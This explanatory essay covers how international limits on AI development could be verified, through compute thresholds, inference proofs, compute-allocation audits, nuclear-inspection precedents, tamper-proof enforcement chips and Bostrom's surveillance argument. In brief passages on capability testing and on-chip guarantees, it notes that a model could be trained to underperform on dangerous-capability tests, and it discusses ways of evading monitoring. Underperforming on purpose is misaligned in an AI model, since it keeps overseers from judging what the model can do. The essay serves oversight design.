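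No search can cover every small computer room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes excluding data centres whose chips are too few or too weak for a large training run, with inspections to confirm the numbers, which would make the work far more manageable. But developers are getting better at training one model across several distant sites, so a cluster that is harmless alone may become useful in combination, and the exemption would have to cover fewer sites. Seferis and Fist are more optimistic about detecting developers who split up their work to avoid regulation. Their paper, *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, concludes that cloud providers could probably do so.

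### Sorting permitted work from restricted work

A complete shutdown would be the easiest rule to check, because any large data centre still running would be in breach. But it would be very expensive, since the same chips serve hospitals, businesses and the public. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools aren't ready. On this view, better tools would let the data centres reopen, making an agreement cheaper and so more likely.

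The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* reports early results suggesting that patterns of power consumption can help distinguish AI training from other computing. A power meter doesn't need access to a company's code or data, so companies should find it easier to accept than an inspector who can log in to their systems. But it could at best identify the kind of work, since two training runs with the same power use could produce very different models.

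Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a cryptographic prototype for checking which model wrote an answer. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its model's parameters, and each answer comes with a proof that those parameters produced it. The proof reveals nothing about the parameters. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that regulators could use such proofs to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models.

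Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. One Nvidia H100 chip produced proofs at about 110 tokens (word fragments) a second, so 1,000 tokens took about nine seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. But producing a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally, which rules out proving every answer.

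Sampling could make the extra computation manageable. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to 9.5% to a provider's chip time. By the earlier formula, if 1% of the answers came from an unapproved model, 459 random proofs would have a 99% chance of revealing it, as long as the provider couldn't predict which answers the regulator would choose. Even a full set of valid proofs would show only that the approved model wrote those answers, and wouldn't account for chips that were doing something else.

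FlashProve also covers only inference, which means running a finished model. Some researchers would start there, because confirming that monitored chips only run permitted models could support a worldwide pause on training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the field's effort into this approach. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is technically harder, but it would let some training continue. The warning seems right, because governments that can verify only a complete halt can't offer each other anything milder.

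The field is growing, and much of the work is still experimental. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss methods ranging from cryptographic proofs and re-running computations to physical sensors. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre. Such a data centre would be a useful test, because a method that works on one chip may be too slow, or raise too many false alarms, when thousands of chips are serving customers.

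### Accounting for a whole company's compute

Limits on individual training runs miss much of what an AI company does with its chips, such as testing new algorithms, generating training data and running AI agents that write code. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide all their compute among AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports.

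The auditors would check that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. They can use sampling for the first check, but the second again requires a search for undeclared chips. Lifland argues, with medium confidence, that nearly every plan to slow AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs both. Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, auditors would need to know what all of a company's internal chips are running to confirm that it isn't yet using a new model for research.

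*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such accounts would work. For each job, the company logs the chip-hours, the chip type, the time, who or what started it, and the model or data involved. It converts the different chips to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide which jobs advance AI capabilities. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, for example because a new rack of chips wasn't yet in use. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

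In the proposal's illustration of a company under no restrictions, capabilities work takes 66% of compute, with 64% going to research and development and 2% to customer traffic that the company later uses to improve its models. Serving other customer traffic takes 19%, and the rest goes to safeguards, other research and idle chips. Under a slowdown, capabilities work falls to 20% and serving customers takes 51%. These figures are invented, but they show why the proposal might appeal to companies more than a shutdown would, since the chips taken off research can still earn money.

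Classifying how computing power is used is the weak point. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities, including safety research that also does so, and they admit that this is hard to define crisply. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) adds that the counting rules shouldn't discourage responsible risk management. For instance, a company has a reason to run fewer safety tests if they use up its allowance.

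Random checks can also help detect capabilities work that has been classified as something else. Each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, picked at random in proportion to the compute they use. If 10% of the compute in that group belonged to capabilities work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. At 1%, the chance would be only 26%. A reader would still have to recognise the project as capabilities work from its description.

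Dean and Larsen estimate that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies are under heavy pressure to mislead the auditors. The estimate assumes measures beyond the basic procedure, which they consider too weak to verify a slowdown. It also depends on how well auditors deal with companies using outside compute or labeling capabilities work as something else, which are among the problems that worry Dean and Larsen most. They want companies to state explicitly that they do neither, in a document with real legal penalties for false statements.

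Suppose the 6% means six percentage points of a company's compute. A company that reported 20% for capabilities work might be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. So the accounts would be good enough to confirm a large slowdown, but much less useful for ruling out a single forbidden run. If the company had a million H100s, 6% would be 60,000 chips. Running at 10^15 operations a second each, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days, which is more than the threshold in California's SB 53. Real training runs don't use chips at full speed, but even at half speed the total would be 8 × 10^25.

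Requiring companies to publish their safety research could avoid some of the arguments about how to classify it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose results and code they publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used the published share for capabilities research would be using its own compute to benefit its competitors. Auditors could mainly check that the company had published the work, without having to judge its purpose. However, companies might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant. The proposal therefore starts the safety share at about 5% and raises it if the arrangement works.

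### How better algorithms erode a threshold

A limit on operations is useful only while dangerous capabilities need that many operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 4.6 × 10^23 in three years, and a law that still set its limit at 10^26 would allow a run with more than 200 times the necessary compute.

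The exact rate is uncertain, but even a much slower one is a problem for a fixed limit. If efficiency only tripled each year, after three years the same capability would need about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, or 1/27 of the original limit.

A model can already be among the best in the world and still fall below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of these models' training compute had typically been too high.

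Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but inspections would become much harder. In Shavit's worldwide example, 232 inspectors could police a limit of about 10^25 operations. After three years of sixfold annual gains, a run with the same capability would use 1/216 as much compute, and so a much smaller share of the world's chips. Catching it with the same probability would take about 50,000 inspectors, even if the number and speed of the chips didn't change. The lower limit would also apply to many more companies and universities, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

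Shavit anticipated this objection and replied that society may most need to watch the largest training runs, which should remain easy to detect. This is reasonable if the main concern is unfamiliar abilities in the most advanced models. It doesn't help with an ability already known to be dangerous, such as designing a pathogen, because that ability stays dangerous even once smaller runs can produce it.

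A regulator could instead measure what a model can do and adjust the rules accordingly. The AI Futures Project would use regular capability tests, including tests of unreleased models, to decide whether the minimum shares for customers and safety are high enough. Capability is closer than chip counts to what people are worried about. But auditors would need access to the models, and companies would have a reason to make their models perform badly on the tests, so testing can't fully replace counting chips.

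Compute limits can also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes them, if they apply to research as well as to final training runs. Developers find better algorithms partly through experiments, which use chips. Kaplan, who credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities, still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Lifland warns that if a government delays only the large training runs, researchers will keep accumulating better methods. Capabilities could then jump suddenly once the government approves a run. This is a strong reason to account for all of a company's compute, even though one forbidden run might fit within the margin of error.

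### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Arms control has a long record of rivals trying to check on each other. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive inspections.

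As Daley explains, each number reflected a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. Neither came from a technical calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that instruments recorded 70 ambiguous tremors in a year and that one was a secret test. Three random inspections would find it about 4% of the time, and seven would find it 10% of the time. In practice, inspectors would visit the most suspicious sites, which would improve their chances, but neither three nor seven inspections could have provided certainty. An AI agreement would need the same kind of judgment. The sampling formula shows how many checks give a 90% chance of detection, but governments still have to decide whether 90% is enough.

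More inspections also created more opportunities for spying. Daley expects this problem to be severe for AI, and tests this on an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Records detailed enough to reassure China might also reveal how an American company trains its models. If the companies remove those details, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand still more access. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because the tools that detect a violation can also extract more secrets from the same records. Trusted clusters and cryptographic proofs would reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy, though both sides would first have to trust the equipment.

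Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, distinguishes the IAEA's work from arms-control verification, a difference that AI proposals often blur. The IAEA mainly checks civilian nuclear programmes inside individual countries, and aims to detect in good time if anyone diverts enough material to matter for weapons. Arms-control verification takes place between states, which negotiate the rules and methods for each agreement. Audits of AI companies under national law are more like the IAEA's work, while a deal between the United States and China would be arms control, and the two governments would have to negotiate the inspectors' powers. Panda concludes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and expects the same for AI.

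Even so, imperfect verification can be very useful. A government that knows little about a rival's programme tends to plan for the worst, which can push it into an expensive race. Regular inspections let it rule out some possibilities. They also discourage violations, even when detection is far from certain. If each month's checks have an independent 50% chance of exposing a forbidden run, a three-month run has an 87.5% chance of being exposed before it ends. A company that would lose its licence, or a government that would lose the agreement, may not want to take that risk.

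Demanding the strictest possible checks can be counterproductive. Shavit draws this lesson from the history of arms control, where very strict verification may have made countries less likely to comply. A system that adds 1% to the cost of training is much easier to accept than one that adds 20%.

Technical cooperation can also start before governments agree on limits. In the Joint Verification Experiment of the late 1980s, American and Soviet scientists tried out monitoring methods together at nuclear test sites. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), the experiment helped later progress on arms control. The Lowy Institute article suggests that countries without frontier laboratories could contribute to similar work on AI, since they have no companies of their own to favour and less use for a rival's secrets. It proposes Australia,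 which hosts 21 monitoring facilities for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral.

The nuclear comparison has a serious weakness. Some arms-control agreements worked partly because each side could still retaliate if the other cheated a little. Daley warns that AI may offer no such balance, because a large enough lead could become permanent. A government that believed this might accept almost certain exposure if it came after the model was finished, so inspectors would have to catch the training run early. Shavit's scheme allows for this by looking for runs that have reached only a fraction of the limit, but catching smaller runs takes more checks. In the worldwide example, catching runs at a tenth of the limit would take about 2,300 inspectors instead of 232.

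## Chips that enforce rules by themselves

Inspectors can check only some of a data centre's chips, and only if the owner lets them in. Engineers could instead build part of the inspector's job into the chip. The chip could report how it is used in a form the owner can't forge, which is monitoring, or block forbidden work, which is prevention. Both approaches need many of the same parts.

### From a secret key to a refusal

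The first part is a secure module, a protected area of the chip that stores a secret number called a private key. Even the chip's owner can't read this key. The module signs messages with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that Apple and Intel already sell devices with similar protected areas.

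The module can use a key to sign a statement, called an attestation, about what the chip is or what it is running. A regulator sends the chip a new random number, and the module signs it together with, for example, a hash of the chip's control software. The owner can't reuse an old answer because it would contain the wrong random number.

The same exchange can show roughly where the chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a trusted computer in Singapore sends the number and receives a signed reply 10 milliseconds later. Light covers 3,000 kilometres in that time, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 30 milliseconds. A distant chip can't pass this test unless someone has extracted its key, though a nearby chip can fail if its connection is slow.

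Reporting on the chip's work is harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a second processor, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction and exchange encrypted messages with the guarantee processors on other chips. If 1,000 chips each perform 6 × 10^21 operations in a training run, their guarantee processors can add up the counts and sign a statement that the run used fewer than 10^25 operations, without revealing the exact total of 6 × 10^24.

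A chip can also require a licence that an outside party has to renew. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest that existing chips might need only a firmware change to do this. A regulator would renew the licence only after auditors had seen evidence that the chip's recent work followed the rules.

The length of the licence determines how much computation a developer can do before the chips need a new one. Fifty thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 23 days. A developer with a new three-month licence could therefore finish a forbidden run long before the licence expired. With a one-week licence, the chips would stop after about 3 × 10^25 operations.

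Checking the rules before the code runs removes this delay. The guarantee processor could block any training run above a certain size unless it included required safety tests, and stop the run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous capabilities. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might train a model to do badly on such tests, and that preventing this is a very difficult open problem.

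The last part protects the others. If sensors detect somebody trying to open the chip's enclosure, the module erases its private key. The chip can then no longer sign reports, so nobody can use it to certify false ones. In a stricter version, the chip also destroys some of its circuits and never works again. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

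### Location checks, flexible guarantees and proof-only processors

Three proposals use these parts to very different degrees.

| Part | Location check | Flexible guarantees | Proof-only processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private key in the chip | Only if the chip answers signals | Yes | Yes |
| Report on location | Yes | Optional | Not in the basic scheme |
| Report on workload | No | Yes | Not in the basic scheme |
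| Licence to renew | No | Optional | Not in the basic scheme |
| Rule check before code runs | No | Optional | Always |
| Key erased on tampering | No | Yes | Yes |

Location checks are the closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have given the government 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips for export. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June for the annual defence bill, is a considerably milder version. It allows a year, and exporters might satisfy it with on-site audits or signed declarations from a trusted American company instead of signals from the chip. It doesn't direct the government to require kill switches, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to the hardware. It also excludes chips inside the United States, so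 it would not restrain an American developer at home.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on December 8. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill included new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week. The requirements were therefore close to passing but not yet law. The bill would also direct the Commerce Department to require a licence for remote access to AI chips. This covers an important gap in tracking, since a customer in another country can rent a chip over the internet while the chip stays where it should be.

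In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not answer the magazine's questions. However, Nvidia already sells a tool that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres, which makes Foster's account easier to believe. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 under which an advanced chip could not connect until somebody had verified its operating licence.

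Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, consist of the guarantee processor and its sealed enclosure. The British agency ARIA commissioned the design, and Dalrymple and Ammann of the Safeguarded AI programme helped write it. The guarantees are flexible because software updates can change the rules. The chip's owner might use the system only to support claims about its own work, or a group of states might use it to enforce limits on training. An especially useful option is to encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved chips, with its safeguards in place. A developer could then let customers abroad use the model privately without giving them a copy they could alter.

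Tegmark and Omohundro propose a much stricter processor, which would run only proof-carrying code. They compare its rules to laws of physics, because running forbidden software on it would be as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. They would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then AI chips, and then the factories and supply chains that produce the chips.

A strict version would stop nearly all current AI work, because no frontier model has been proven safe. Flexible guarantees are more practical because they can start with limits on something a machine can count, such as operations. But they provide much weaker assurance, since a model can stay below such a limit and still be dangerous.

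### Why proof and monitoring need each other

Proof-only hardware would restrict open-weight models too, as Tegmark and Omohundro point out. No measure applied to the model or the developer can match this, because somebody who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards. The altered model would still have to run on a chip, and a proof-only chip would reject it.

On-chip enforcement works only if nearly every capable chip makes the same check. Suppose the world has ten million advanced chips and 99% of them enforce the rule. The other 100,000, running at 10^15 operations a second each, could together complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under 12 days. A single owner might struggle to collect them all, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips and may need only one server. To keep every dangerous downloaded model from running, enforcement would have to reach almost every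 machine that could run one.

Tegmark and Omohundro accept this and want their rule for hardware providers to be a global standard. In practice that means worldwide control over computing, because someone has to decide what all those chips may run, inspect the factories and find the chips that are outside the system. The scheme relies on proof to avoid trusting people, but it needs very extensive monitoring to reach those who don't comply.

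Monitoring in turn needs proofs of compliance that don't reveal secrets, because inspections thorough enough to satisfy a rival can also expose them. Petrie and colleagues propose using the chip instead of a neutral inspector, whom major powers would find very hard to agree on. The chip would examine everything but disclose only whether the developer had kept to the agreement.

A government will accept this only if it can trust the chip's reports. A Chinese official who receives a signed report from an American data centre needs to know that the software counted correctly and that the chip has no hidden way to produce false reports. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose publishing the full design and having experts from each side take apart random samples of the hardware. The guarantee processor's software is also a good candidate for formal proof because, unlike a frontier model, it can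 be fairly small and have a precise specification, for example that the reported count never falls below the true one.

Cryptographic proofs such as FlashProve's serve a related purpose but take far more chip time. A trusted guarantee processor could support similar claims using much less chip time by monitoring the work as it happens, but everyone would then have to trust the hardware.

The proofs that make monitoring acceptable to rivals therefore have to show much less than a proof that an AI is safe. They concern counting, signing and keeping data private, which engineers can already specify well. But they don't reveal what somebody will do with the results of a computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses. The computation may be the same whether its owner plans to repair the weaknesses or exploit them, so the chip can't detect which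 is intended.

### Chips already sold and chips made elsewhere

Rules built into new chips would take years to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the necessary hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Figures from the research group Epoch AI suggest that the previous generation would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts serious work. If that work began in January 2027, the process would end between late 2030 and late 2034, although Petrie and Aarne wanted systems ready for large-scale use by 2027.

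This estimate covers only frontier work. Old chips can still run trained models, and better algorithms steadily increase what those chips can do. Replacing old chips is therefore a reasonable way to guard against a huge secret training run, but a poor way to guard against a small group misusing a model it has downloaded.

Petrie and Aarne describe three faster options for existing chips:

- A technician could add a guarantee processor to each server, perhaps by replacing the part that connects it to the network. An attacker could separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one.
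- A firmware update could make chips report on their use or require licences. It would usually need the manufacturer's help and would rely on whatever protection the chip already had.
- Software on the server's main processor would be the easiest for outsiders to develop, but attackers can generally alter or replace software more easily than firmware.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that owners would accept 1% to 2% in extra costs under typical conditions, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong high-level political support. A government that wants to cover all existing chips quickly would probably have to start with the weaker options and accept that a capable opponent could get around some of them.

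Other manufacturers are a harder problem than existing chips, because they can keep making chips without controls. If American chips must carry a tracker and foreign chips don't, some buyers will switch. Huizenga's text would let the government waive the requirement if it unduly burdens American firms and enough foreign chips are available without trackers. The waiver would help American companies, but it would apply just when the controls had stopped covering much of the market.

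The Chinese government already sees these controls as hostile. In July it denounced the package of chip bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A tracking system designed to keep chips out of China is a poor basis for one that China would later have to trust, but the engineering could still be useful if both countries eventually redesigned the system together.

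Any state that can make its own chips could also leave an agreement by producing some without a guarantee processor. Using a simple game-theoretic model, Petrie and colleagues found that an agreement would be stable if cheating gave a state at most a 75% chance of winning the race, racing carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

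To see roughly why those figures matter, suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. At the limits, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping the agreement. If slow detection raised the chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.22, and the agreement would probably fail. A factory could still make chips without the enforcement hardware, so the agreement's stability depends on finding such a factory quickly.

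### When the owner is a state

A company that tampers with its chips risks prosecution, but a government may have excellent laboratories, years to work on the chips and no court that can punish it. How much protection the hardware needs depends on whether the chip only reports how it is used or also blocks uses that break the rules.

Petrie and Aarne think that if a chip only has to report, it is enough for tampering to leave visible traces. Inspectors can then check a random sample of chips, as long as the state keeps letting them in. A state that expels them can open every enclosure without worrying about traces. If a chip must keep refusing forbidden work even then, it has to disable itself before the state gains control of it.

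Tegmark and Omohundro note that an attacker might deliberately trigger a self-disabling mechanism to deprive the owner of the chips. Accidental triggering would also be expensive. If one chip in 1,000 mistakenly detected tampering each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them.

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 list of open challenges includes proving that the hardware detects every physically possible attack. This would be extremely hard, because the proof would need a model of every way to interfere with a physical object. For now, it is safer to assume that a determined state could defeat some chips, and to design the system so that defeating one doesn't expose the rest. Giving each chip its own key helps, because an attacker who steals a key can then impersonate only one chip.

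### Who holds the keys?

The most valuable key is the one that signs updates, which is kept outside the chips. Whoever holds it can change the rules on all the chips at once. If the chips need regular updates to keep working, the holder can also shut them down by withholding them. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an update about every three months, so that a chip that missed one would stop working.

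If the United States alone held this key, it could switch off another country's AI services during a dispute, including those in hospitals and banks. Few governments would knowingly buy such chips if they had an alternative. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse", and they would require several major states to approve each rule, so that even a very powerful state couldn't easily use the rules for its own political ends.

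But shared control could cause a worldwide shutdown that nobody wanted. If the states argued for more than three months without signing anything, every chip would stop, including those doing harmless work. Petrie and colleagues include permanently allowing some workloads among the possible rules, which could keep essential services running. The more workloads the states allowed this way, the less they would have to fear from a deadlock, though someone might disguise forbidden work as permitted work.

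Chips that only report avoid much of this problem, since no key holder can use them to stop anyone's work. They seem a much more realistic basis for a first agreement between rivals. But they don't physically restrain a party that doesn't comply, so governments still need a way to respond when reports show a violation or stop arriving.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography

Every signed report, licence and update depends on the assumption that nobody can forge a signature in a reasonable time. Cryptographers have good evidence for this but no proof. Proving it would settle the unsolved P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A formal proof can therefore show that a chip accepts only updates with valid signatures, but it can't guarantee that the right people made those signatures.

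A proof checker inside the chip can reject an invalid proof without needing a signature. However, the chip still has to receive its safety specification from someone, and an attacker who forged a signature could replace a strict specification with an empty one that every program would pass.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so users need to replace the affected algorithms. According to the statement, the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, which rest on different mathematics.

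The companies had told the US government promptly, and they are withholding their methods. They also now plan to switch their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed the government's call for a faster switch.

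The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any AI chip's attestation relies on one. The discovery is still a serious warning for hardware enforcement, because a mathematical method for forging signatures could work against every chip that used the same algorithm, and inspectors who opened the enclosures would find nothing wrong. Physical tampering, by contrast, usually has to be done chip by chip and may leave marks. AI models found these weaknesses, and enforcement chips are supposed to restrain models at least as capable.

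Designers can reduce this risk by using post-quantum signatures from the start and by making the signature algorithm replaceable. The replacement has to happen before attackers can forge the old signatures. A chip that trusts only the old algorithm needs an update signed with it to switch to the new one, and it would accept a forged update as readily as a real one. Some chips have their first verification key built permanently into the circuits, so their owners may have to replace the hardware.

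## Surveillance of people as a safeguard

Old or foreign chips may lack enforcement hardware, in which case they will run any program their owners load. If such a program could help one person kill millions, a government that had lost track of the chip could still try to watch the person. Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which discusses AI as only one example of a dangerous technology.

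### Drawing from the urn

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet pulled out a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, and adds that people can't put a ball back once it is out.

A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would have failed eventually because other physicists would have made the same discovery, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries.

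The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. The default condition is the present world order, which has three features:

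- Preventive policing is limited. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- Global governance is limited. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

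Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | Global governance |
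| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, and sometimes policing |
| 0 | Well-meaning people use a technology with a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution, as long as others hold back too |

An AI model that let anyone design a pandemic virus would create a Type 1 vulnerability, the only type for which surveillance is central. Bostrom's own AI example belongs to Type 2a. In it, the leading developer in a race to build superintelligence may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a competitor who takes greater risks.

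Bostrom also considers halting technology and changing people's motives, but finds neither sufficient. He thinks halting all invention would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing the most dangerous work and speeding up protective work. Changing motives would do little against Type 1 vulnerabilities. Nobody knows how many willing attackers a future technology would require, so he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers lowers it by 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty covers three to six orders, the risk falls by only 5% to 10%, which matches his estimate.

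He concludes that if the world is vulnerable, a general ability to stabilise it would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

### A camera around every neck

Preventive policing here means intercepting people while they are preparing an attack. Bostrom illustrates an extreme version with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activity. If something looks suspicious, a human officer reviews the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may remove the tag only where other sensors already cover the space. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and both machines and people monitor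 the officers for abuse.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP if it cost about $140 per person a year. For 8 billion people, that would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

Bostrom concludes that there is a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason that other considerations might outweigh, and he doesn't try to settle whether they do. Critics, however, often treat the Panopticon as a recommendation. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* acknowledges that his conclusion is only *pro tanto*, but elsewhere attributes to him the view that even a small credence in the hypothesis requires continuous surveillance of everyone on earth. Bostrom argues that the reason for surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis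 is probable. He leaves that probability open, though he thinks nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. He does write that it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack surveillance machinery, but he is discussing an imagined pathogen with which a single user could kill billions.

Bostrom adds to the confusion in his summary by stating, with little qualification, that a general defence against such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". But he suggests starting with much narrower steps, such as tracking key biological equipment and checking the backgrounds of some laboratory staff.

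Bostrom's argument about timing is harder to dismiss. A surveillance system would take years to build, but a government might have only hours or days of warning if, say, a blogger explained how to turn a newly published result into a weapon. It could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused. He admits that this would be a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on.

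### Eight million false alarms

Even an honest government would struggle to tell attackers from everyone else. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If the share were only one in ten million, 800 of the world's 8 billion people would be dangerous. Suppose a screen flags 99.9% of dangerous people and clears 99.9% of innocent ones.

The screen flags about 799 of the 800. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of nearly 8 billion people, or about 8 million. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is therefore

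799 / (799 + 8,000,000) ≈ 1 in 10,000

Innocent people outnumber dangerous ones by ten million to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. If a screen wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent people, acting on it alone would mean locking up 10,000 of them for every real plotter. Bostrom imagines that the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people per plotter after attacks had ruined a few great cities. Even that ratio would require a screen that correctly cleared 99.999% of innocent people.

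Police could investigate before arresting anyone. If this second check were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 8,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion, along with 798 dangerous ones. A third such check would leave about eight innocent people. The work is manageable if the screening happens once a year, because 8 million investigations at ten hours each would occupy 50,000 full-time investigators. If the screening produced 8 million new false alarms every day, the investigations would occupy about 18 million investigators.

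The mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Every check that examines the same behaviour may flag a vaccine researcher who orders pathogen samples or a novelist who reads about poisons. If the second check cleared only 90% of the 8 million innocent people flagged by the first, 800,000 would remain. Bostrom mentions sending each suspicious clip, with identities removed, to 100 random citizens and alerting the authorities only if at least ten want an investigation. Reviewing 8 million clips this way would take 800 million viewings, which would help little if the same misleading detail fooled most viewers.

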